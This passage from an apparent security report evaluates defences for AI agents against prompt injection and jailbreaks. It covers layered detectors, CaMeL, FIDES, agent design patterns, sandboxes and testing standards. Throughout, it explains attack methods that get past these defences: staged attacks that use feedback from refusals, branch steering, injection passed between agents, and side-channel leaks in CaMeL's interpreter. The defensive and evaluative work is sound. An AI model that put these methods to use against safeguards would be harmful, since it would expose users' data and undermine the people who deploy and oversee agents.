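Layers can miss the same attacks even if their makers shared no code or data, because some attacks are harder for any layer to catch. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and every layer catches them, while 20% are subtle and each layer independently misses a random half of those. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but three layers together miss 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 12.5% of them through, and one who can find the attacks that all three layers miss will succeed every time.

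Adding layers can increase false positives, because a harmless message has to pass every layer. Three layers that each block 2% of harmless messages could together block almost 6%.

### Two judges and a list of rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between layers that check an agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed patterns that ordinary code matches against the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

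The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%. By the same calculation, two judges that each missed 10.5% should together have missed 1.1%, or about 6 actions, but they missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help.

This is good evidence that a second judge adds much less than its own accuracy suggests, but weaker evidence that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested for independence directly and couldn't establish it, largely because there were so few joint misses. Even a layer that fails independently of the others can be too weak to help much. The rules did much worse on a collection about cloud systems that they hadn't been written for, missing 53% of the dangerous actions.

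A more accurate layer doesn't necessarily make the whole stack safer either. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges together already caught every additional action it flagged. A vendor could truthfully advertise that improvement to a customer whose other layers already catch the same actions.

The results also depended on whether referring a dangerous action to a person counted as catching it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions instead of blocking them, and counting those referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. Counting referrals as misses may be closer to practice, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

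Nobody in this experiment was trying to get past the layers. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so even the 1.3% figure is weak evidence of how the pair would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### Attacks on the whole stack

In *STACK* (AAAI, 2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues attacked a layered defence against jailbreaks. One classifier screened the user's request, a model answered it, and a second classifier screened the answer. The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests. That favoured the defence, since most products could not tolerate so many refusals.

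None of the standard attacks succeeded on a set of requests for severely harmful information. The researchers then attacked the components one at a time and combined the results, and this staged attack succeeded 71% of the time. A version they developed against a different pipeline succeeded 33% of the time on this one.

The staged attack depended on knowing which component had blocked a request, and that kind of feedback greatly reduces the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose three independent layers each block nine tries in ten. An attacker who has to get past all three by luck needs about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked a try, and can keep whatever already works against the others, needs about ten per layer, or 30 in total. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever component it came from. They also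 point out that the pipeline gave partial protection, since even the staged attack did worse than the best standard attack did against the model with no classifiers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven jailbreak defences around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Their attacker knew which defence it faced. With no defence, 74% of attempts succeeded. One defence, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests, reduced that rate to 3%. Of the other six, five made no measurable difference and one reduced the rate only to 65%.

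With all seven layers in place, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, too close to the 3% for the one effective layer alone to show that the other six added any security. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the effective layer alone. Those prompts were counterparts of the harmful ones, so the stack would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests, but the other six layers still made the system far less useful. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the effective layer 19% of the time.

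The researchers also removed that layer and attacked the remaining six together, and 57% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives an estimate of about 14%. That is too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplication counts them six times. A more careful estimate, the share of harmful requests on which all six defences had failed separately, is 47%. Even this estimate was too optimistic, although it allows for overlap, and the same was true for all four pairs of defences they tested.

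Prompt injection detectors seem to have a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues got past several running at once, probably because the detectors had been trained in similar ways and all tended to miss injections that read like office memos.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* reports a more encouraging result for a product with 34 detectors. All 20 inputs in an attack designed to evade one detector got past it, but the full set caught them all. This was an easy test of the other 33 detectors, because the attack wasn't designed to evade them. The full set missed 8 of 30 injections that had been reworded to fit into long business documents.

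### OpenAI's case for layers

The best argument for layers doesn't need them to be independent. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI describes a defence that keeps changing in response to new attacks:

1. A model trained to attack the browser agent writes an injection and tries it in a simulator. It gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and uses this to revise the injection.
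2. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it.
3. OpenAI uses the same records to improve the layers outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt.
4. If outside attackers start using a new technique, OpenAI imitates it and puts it through the same process.

OpenAI has advantages over criminals in finding attacks first. It can read reasoning that it hides from outsiders, it knows its own defences, and it can spend a great deal on computing. If it finds most attacks first, criminals have to search harder for the rest, and each attack they find may stop working within weeks. Many would presumably give up once an attack cost more to develop than it earned. On this view, a layer with a known weakness can still be worth having, because attackers need time to get through it.

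This strategy is sensible and resembles how email providers deal with spam, but it doesn't amount to a guarantee, and OpenAI doesn't present it as one. The post concedes that prompt injection may never be fully solved and says that the nature of these attacks makes deterministic guarantees challenging. The argument supports the claim that, over time, attacks succeed less often and a successful attack takes more effort.

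Both parts of that claim are measurable, but the post gives no figures for either. Tech Digest reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful attacks.

### What would show that the loop works

To show a falling rate, OpenAI would have to repeat the same attacks on successive versions of the agent and also search for new attacks on each version with the same budget. Repeating the attacks would test whether known vulnerabilities stay fixed. The new searches are needed to test whether other vulnerabilities are getting harder to find, because an agent could learn to resist every known attack and be no harder to attack in other ways.

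To show how much effort an attack takes, a vendor could publish how many tries, or how much computing, an attacker needs before the first success. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, report that their staged attack took 507 hours on a data-centre chip, and the transferred version took 15. Publishing this measurement for each release would let readers see whether the effort required was rising, and whether it was already more than their likely attackers would put in.

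OpenAI's claim to find attacks before outsiders do can also be tested. If outside researchers reported 20 working attacks and OpenAI had already found 15 of them, its search would be finding roughly three-quarters of the attacks such researchers can find. The time from discovery to repair matters too, since users remain exposed until the update reaches them.

OpenAI has since published some of this. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that one class of direct injection, which OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that OpenAI can mostly fix a weakness once it knows about it, but it doesn't show how the newer model handles attacks that OpenAI hasn't found.

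In August OpenAI added more results to the model's system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The 0.05% figure calls for some caution if OpenAI trained Sol against the same attacker, as its post on Atlas recommends. Sol did slightly worse on the indirect tests than Terra and Luna, although Anthropic's comparison had ranked it ahead of the other GPT-5.6 models. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the test, so a trend is meaningful only if the test stays the same.

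The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. These are the right two tests for jailbreaks. Publishing both results for every release, along with the attackers' budget, would make claims about a model's resistance to jailbreaks much easier to check.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, past their guardrails in June, six months after OpenAI's post. This would refute a guarantee, but it is compatible with a falling rate of successful attacks. It also doesn't show whether attacks had come to require more effort, because there is no figure for how long LayerX needed.

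### Layers that fail for different reasons

A second detector checks the same text as the first, so a persuasive enough memo may get past both and mislead the model too. A network restriction doesn't depend on the text. If ordinary code lets an agent contact only two approved addresses, the wording of the memo can't add a third.

OpenAI combines layers this way in ChatGPT. Training makes the model refuse most attempts to extract private information. When an attempt convinces the model, a separate mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. Safe Url can miss a transfer, but because it checks where the data is going rather than whether the request sounded legitimate, a memo that fools the model doesn't automatically defeat it.

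Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June, relies more heavily on restrictions. It switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). This removes several routes a prompt injection could use to send data out.

Restrictions can fail as well. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a software bug in ChatGPT's web page preview feature that let specially crafted content get round the restrictions and send chats to an attacker. OpenAI has patched it. A patch can close a bug like that completely, whereas a detector retrained on one memo may still miss the next. The bug also has nothing to do with how convincing a memo is, which gives at least some reason to expect the two layers to fail separately, although an attacker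 who knows about both weaknesses can still use them together.

The number of layers that matter depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the letting agency installs two detectors and blocks its assistant from contacting outside addresses. A tenant who wants the assistant to send a neighbour's bank details to an outside server has to get past the detectors and the block. The block doesn't affect a tenant who wants a draft reply that waives a late fee, because the draft stays within the agency until a member of staff sends it. Against that attack, the agency has only the two detectors, which are the same kind of layer, and whatever attention the staff member pays to the draft.

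*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares the two kinds of layer in a simulation. Marking untrusted text and adding detectors cut the success rate of a single injection from 62.8% to 6.6%, but an attacker with 25 tries always succeeded. This is partly because the simulation assumes that these layers weaken as attempts accumulate. Even without that assumption, 25 independent tries at 6.6% would succeed at least once about 82% of the time.

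The simulation also tested a policy that code enforces outside the model. Adding the detectors and other guardrails to that policy reduced the success rate of single injections to 0.3%, but also prevented 4.5% of ordinary tasks from being completed. When the simulated attacker controlled the model completely, 23.1% of attacks succeeded with or without the guardrails, so only the policy was limiting the damage.

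If one layer guarantees that no email leaves the company, the whole stack has that guarantee, however poor the other layers are, as long as they can't switch that layer off. If no layer has a guarantee, the stack can have one only if someone proves that no attack gets past all the layers together. Multiplying the layers' measured miss rates doesn't prove this, because the product is only an estimate for the attacks tested. The letting agency could reasonably keep its detectors to stop casual attacks, but if it promises tenants that their bank details can't leave by email, it has to rely on the email block for that promise.

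## Guarantees that come from limiting what the system can do

The letting agency's email block works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. Several research teams have designed whole agents around this idea. They assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker and write ordinary code that limits what can happen next, as the NCSC advises. Such systems can offer guarantees in the strict sense, but each covers a particular property *P* that is often narrower than the phrase "secure by design" suggests.

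### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is probably the best-known design of this kind. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design". It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together.

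Suppose a member of staff at the letting agency asks an assistant to send the inventory for Flat 3 to the address that the new tenant gave in her last email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the inventory and sends it.
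2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a wrong answer.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from an outside email.
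5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that someone has written for this purpose. The policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the rent ledger, the ledger isn't forwarded, because the program has no step that opens it and text in the email can't add one. But an attacker could get the quarantined model to return a different address. The program would then follow its planned steps and send the inventory to the wrong person, unless a policy stopped it.

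The right policy isn't obvious. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples forbids sending a message to any recipient taken from untrusted data. This would stop the attack, but it would also block the staff member's request, which required the assistant to take the address from the email. The agency could instead allow only addresses already on the inventory's list of permitted readers. That works if someone has already added the tenant's address to the list, but then the assistant has little need to get it from the email.

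### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't create a new branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policies on every tool call.

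So *A* is anyone who can put text into what the tools return, *P* is these two parts together, and *e* is zero if some substantial assumptions hold. The user's request has to be trustworthy, which it may not be if the user accidentally pastes an attacker's text into it. Someone has to label the data sources correctly and write suitable policies, and the interpreter has to work. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a privileged model that misunderstands the request.

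CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A second put the summary into a message to the third, which could send email. The third agent's planner treated the entire message as its user's request and emailed the details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

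The researchers fixed this by giving the agents a separate channel for untrusted data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. A company that connects two protected agents therefore can't assume that the pair has the guarantee each has alone.

### The loss in completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, without attacks. With policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs (67%) with one model and 34 (71%) with another. With policies on, it completed 18 (37.5%) with each model. When the researchers added attacks, a few succeeded with policies off, but none succeeded in the runs that finished with policies on.

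The 71% task completion rate and the absence of successful attacks come from two different configurations. A vendor could truthfully advertise both results, although no single configuration had achieved them together. Buyers should check that the two figures come from the same configuration.

Separating the planner from the data reduces task completion even without policies. On a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL with no policies had a completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models, and 13.4 points lower with the two strongest. Most failures happened because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its plan.

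Planning ahead is especially hard for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out every likely situation in advance, such as a pop-up appearing or a browser already being open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

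*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected text, on newly generated cases. CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks and completed 27.5% of tasks, while PromptArmor let through 7.5% and completed 90%. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 cases, so the difference in security may be one successful attack against three. These results may understate CaMeL's advantage, because the cases came from a classification of attacks and not from a search for inputs that would beat each defence. An attacker who searched for such inputs might well get far more than 7.5% of attacks past PromptArmor, whereas rewording an injection can't add a step to CaMeL's plan.

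### Labels that restrict an agent as it works

CaMeL's labels come from an older field called information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used it to build FIDES at Microsoft. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

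writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

When a system combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both can read the result, and anyone who could have written either may have influenced it. If the agency's assistant combines a tenant's lease with the landlord's private notes, it can't send the result to the tenant, who isn't allowed to read the notes.

Two policies use these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. Data may leave only through channels where every recipient is permitted to read it.

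Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. It shows its planner trusted results and hides untrusted ones in variables. The design also lets a second model answer a narrow question about hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and give the planner only a yes or no. An attacker can falsify that answer but can't use it to send the planner persuasive text. Costa and colleagues didn't restrict answers this way in their benchmark tests, so their results don't show how well the restriction works.

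In those tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. The last result depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels fitted the test perfectly. A company labelling its own data can't expect such a fit. Second, they inspected and reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES with policies. Some of the attacks they reclassified this way had changed only text and had not affected the agent's actions or leaked anything confidential.

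With GPT-4o as its model, FIDES with policies completed between 41% and 59% of tasks in AgentDojo's four workplaces, while an ordinary agent without policies completed 70% to 99%. The loss depends heavily on how often an agent has to read something before it can tell what to do. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of the banking tasks required this, but only 5% of the tasks in a simulated office did. A company could count such tasks in its own work before deciding whether to accept the restriction.

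Microsoft made FIDES available to developers in May by adding it to its Agent Framework, with a post titled *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The title uses "stop", the verb David C warns about, but "hijacking" narrows the claim to roughly what the policies can enforce. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for coding assistants. In one scenario, a stranger posts a request in a public code repository, hoping that the assistant will copy private code into a public comment. Microsoft writes there that not letting untrusted data influence consequential actions "closes off prompt injection". This is too strong, because Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can still make the second model produce an empty summary.

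### Six patterns for simpler agents

Developers can apply the same principle without a custom interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
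| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the text of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly marked as an invoice |
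| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Falsify a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change what the program processes or sends |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query that the model writes from the message |

The last column is the useful one for a buyer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer "provable resistance to prompt injection" in the abstract, but in the body they write that the patterns "mitigate — if not entirely eliminate" the risk. Both can be right, because the patterns can guarantee which actions an agent takes but usually not what its output contains.

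In CV screening, map-reduce can stop text hidden in one applicant's CV from affecting how the model reads the others. But the model still has to read that CV, so the hidden text can raise its score. The pattern protects an employer much better against data theft than against a dishonest ranking.

### Rules for deciding what an agent may do

David C says the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. FIDES's first formula does something similar for reading data. Strictly applied, the rule would leave an assistant that has read emails from two tenants with only the privileges both tenants share, which may be almost none. The agency could avoid this by starting a fresh session for each tenant.

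*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler check. To prevent data theft, an agent's owner should remove at least one of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or the ability to communicate externally. Even one tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read strangers' posts, open private code and publish changes. Users who combine tools from different makers can easily give an agent all three without noticing, and no single vendor can prevent this.

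Removing one element gives good protection against theft, but the trifecta doesn't cover sabotage. An assistant with no way to contact outsiders could still delete the rent ledger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the third element to include changing anything. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
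- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. Meta claims that the severity of security risks is "deterministically reduced" when an agent follows the rule. This is fair when code removes a property, for example by letting an email assistant write only to trusted recipients. But Meta also counts an agent as following the rule if a person approves each message, even though it warns in the same post that users may confirm blindly. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so human approval does not reduce risk deterministically.

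An agent can also obey the rule and still do harm. For example, hidden text in a CV can change how a recruiter's assistant ranks applicants, even if the assistant only displays the ranking. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's response from the rule's scope as a "lower consequence" outcome, but an applicant could lose a job because of it.

### Sandboxes and Lockdown Mode

A sandbox applies limits from outside the agent's program. The operating system lets the program open certain folders and contact certain network addresses, and blocks everything else, whatever the model outputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent where possible, in addition to using any of the six patterns. Meta's example is a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions, so there are no logged-in accounts for a hostile page to misuse.

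This outer limit is useful because agent software has ordinary bugs, in addition to a model that can be tricked. According to AuthorityGate, Microsoft researchers showed in May 2026 that text processed by an agent built on Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft framework, could give an attacker full control of the computer. They demonstrated this by making the agent open the calculator. In a well-configured sandbox, an attacker who got that far would control only what the sandbox contained.

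However, a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the resources it permits. If a coding agent may edit a project's files, a prompt injection can make it insert a flaw in them. The limit also has to be narrow to be worth much. A sandbox that contains a rent ledger and an open network connection won't keep the ledger from being leaked.

OpenAI applies similar limits in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also disables image retrieval and file downloads, Constantin reports. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode and quoted OpenAI's help page, which states that it does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads, and that they could still affect the accuracy of a reply. OpenAI's description is a good model for a security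 claim because it makes clear what the restriction covers and what it leaves open.

### Misleading content that no rule forbids

Most of these designs still let the attacker influence content, which can be enough to do harm. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the assistant will send the email to the boss, but an injected calendar entry can change the email's contents.

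Attackers can also influence which way a plan goes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Their planner includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement can lead the agent to an attacker's website. The agent never leaves its plan, so control-flow integrity still holds. Policies are little help, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. It might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

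The hardest case is a document whose instructions the user wants the agent to follow. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, and attacked it 1,296 times. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, and CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model. Fraudulent invoices work on human staff for the same reason. Code can check where the file came from, but that check does not help if the user has told the agent to trust the file.

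### Badly written policies and faulty code

People have to write the policies, and each policy protects only against what its author thought of. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies because, they explained, any selection would have been arbitrary and their results would have depended on it. Foerster and colleagues also tested it without policies. A buyer has to choose policies too, and these results don't help with that choice.

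Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express some sensible rules, such as a rule that the agent must close every ticket it opens. Their system checks the whole plan against such rules before the plan runs, and can use a language model to translate the rules from ordinary English into logic. The checker can then prove that the plan obeys the translated rule, but it can't prove that the translation matches what the rule's author meant.

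When a policy would refuse an action, many systems prompt the user to decide, so the guarantee then depends on the user. Microsoft argues that information-flow control helps by prompting users only when it matters and showing them where suspicious data came from. Fewer prompts should make people more careful, but Microsoft would need an experiment like Anthropic's to measure the effect.

The enforcing code can be wrong too. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's interpreter. In the first, a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low, and CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, but anyone who sees it unchanged can infer that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter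 that retries failed plans. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated tries can reveal the rest.

Since outsiders don't write CaMeL's plans, an attacker would probably have to wait for a plan with the right shape to use the first leak. Still, both leaks show that a sound design doesn't guarantee a sound implementation. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits CaMeL with "formal security guarantees" but says some side channels remain. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking works, and that its developers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work. Randori has a machine-checked proof, but its planner can also mark selected untrusted data as acceptable, and the proof doesn't rule out misuse of that ability. The two attacks on Randori succeeded through such misuse.

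### When "secure by design" is an overclaim

A guarantee can hold without protecting anyone. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Control-flow integrity held because every branch was in the plan, but an attacker who controlled the file could use any tool.

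Test results can also exaggerate how much the design contributes. Garby and colleagues examined AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed a step that the plan for the task would never contain. Writing the plan first would normally defeat these attacks without any policy. A score across all 144 is therefore a poor measure of the policies, which matter mainly in the other 47.

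A seller can fairly describe a system as "secure by design" if they can name the security property, the attackers it holds against and the code that enforces it, and if that code is switched on in the product the buyer receives. The description is an overclaim if the seller doesn't name the property, because readers will assume the protection covers whatever they fear most. It is also an overclaim if the last check before a payment is a tired person or another language model.

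### Whether a restricted agent is worth having

People want agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and these designs remove much of that ability. Better engineering may not restore all of it. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack workplace without policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

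Some of the loss is shrinking, however. Stronger models lose less under CaMeL, and FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Nikolaou and colleagues' system shows the planner why a plan broke a rule, so the planner can add a missing approval step and try again. Controlled exceptions also help. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, Randori completed 75% of banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share with policies, but it also allowed those two successful attacks.

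The right comparison also depends on what the company would do otherwise. Losing half the tasks is a serious drawback if the company would otherwise run an unrestricted agent and accept the risk. But if it would otherwise refuse to let any agent near its bank account, an agent that safely does 37.5% of the work is a gain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take this second view, because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They ask which narrower agents would still be useful.

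None of these replies helps much with tasks where the agent has to follow instructions in a stranger's document. For example, the letting agency might want its assistant to pay plumbers from their emailed invoices. The agency could use ordinary code to allow payments only to bank accounts that staff have already entered, up to a fixed amount. A forged invoice could still cause an overpayment, but the money would go to a plumber the agency knows, which is a much smaller problem unless the plumber sent the forgery.

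## What evidence a robustness claim should carry

A programmer can check the letting agency's payment limit by reading the code that enforces it, but nobody can check a detector that way. A buyer has to rely on tests, and usually on the vendor's account of them. Researchers and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice on running such tests. Most of it is for people who build or attack systems, but a buyer can use it to work out what a vendor's report should contain.

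### What existing standards ask for

The most detailed advice predates chatbots and comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for testing image classifiers that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote after a long run of published defences had failed. They ask for a precise threat model, because without one either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment could. They also ask testers to attack the complete defence with methods designed for it, to report how it handles harmless inputs, and to publish the code, which saves outsiders a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and a colleague checked a batch of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them.

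Several items on the list check the attack instead of the defence. An attack should succeed more often when it gets more tries or more freedom, and it should work against a similar system that has no defence. If it fails either check, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. The ready-made attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, would fail the second check.

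Another item concerns tests that use several attacks. Let *s*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in scenario *x*, and 0 if it fails. A tester could report the success rate of the best single attack,

max over *a* of [average over *x* of *s*(*x*, *a*)],

but Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a scenario as broken if any of the attacks breaks it:

average over *x* of [max over *a* of *s*(*x*, *a*)].

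Suppose one attack breaks the first ten of 100 scenarios and another breaks the next ten. The first formula gives 10% and the second gives 20%, which is the right figure for an attacker who can try both.

Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. Some worthless defences would probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't. A buyer's list has the same limits, so a buyer can use it to spot a bad test but not to confirm that a test is good.

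Nasr and colleagues give similar advice for language models. They argue that a defence which survives an automated search has met only a minimum standard, and they want companies to give human attackers the details of every defence in the system. In their view a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so its value depends on how hard the testers tried. Nasr and colleagues don't specify how much effort is enough.

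In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it too, and to measure security and usefulness together. One product is then clearly better than another only if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. Testing can't prove that a system is safe, but NIST considers it worthwhile because it can close off enough routes to make an attack more trouble than most attackers will take. But NIST "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should use such evidence to decide whether to deploy a system, which the letting agency needs to know.

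NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets closer by testing agents itself. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a further test with five attacker goals, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

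CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each attacker's goal, because an average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the theft of a user's files. The model it tested is old, but the advice on method still applies. CAISI doesn't suggest what attack success rate would be acceptable. Official methods may also change, since a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked the public for information on securing agents.

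In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a European Standard for securing AI systems (ETSI, 2025). It followed an April specification, TS 104 223. Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the December standard, developers *shall* test a system before they release it, and the organisation deploying it *shall* test it again. Both *should* use independent testers, and developers *should* share their findings. A vendor could therefore comply without showing the letting agency any test results, although it would have to disclose any threats it couldn't resolve. The provisions on testing set no measure of success and no pass mark.

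ETSI's press release (2026) describes the standard as a framework to "shield" AI systems from increasingly sophisticated threats, but the standard itself warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

OWASP has two documents for testers in addition to its Top 10 lists. Its AI Testing Guide groups tests by the part of the system they examine, such as the application, the model or the data. Its AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can check one by one, at three levels of strictness. Both are far more thorough than the cheat sheet's 14 strings. But a reviewer who confirms that an application screens its input still needs an adaptive test to find out how often the screen fails.

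### The minimum report

These documents, together with the tests that went wrong, suggest ten items that a vendor should give a buyer.

| Item | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The product on sale may differ from the one in the test, and a strict setting makes a different detector from a loose one. |
| Threat model | A rate measured on misbehaving users may not apply to strangers who send email. |
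| Attack method and budget | The same detector let through 0% of the attacks in one test and 71% in another. |
| What the attackers knew | Criminals can study a product by buying it. A defence may rely on a secret only if the vendor can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. |
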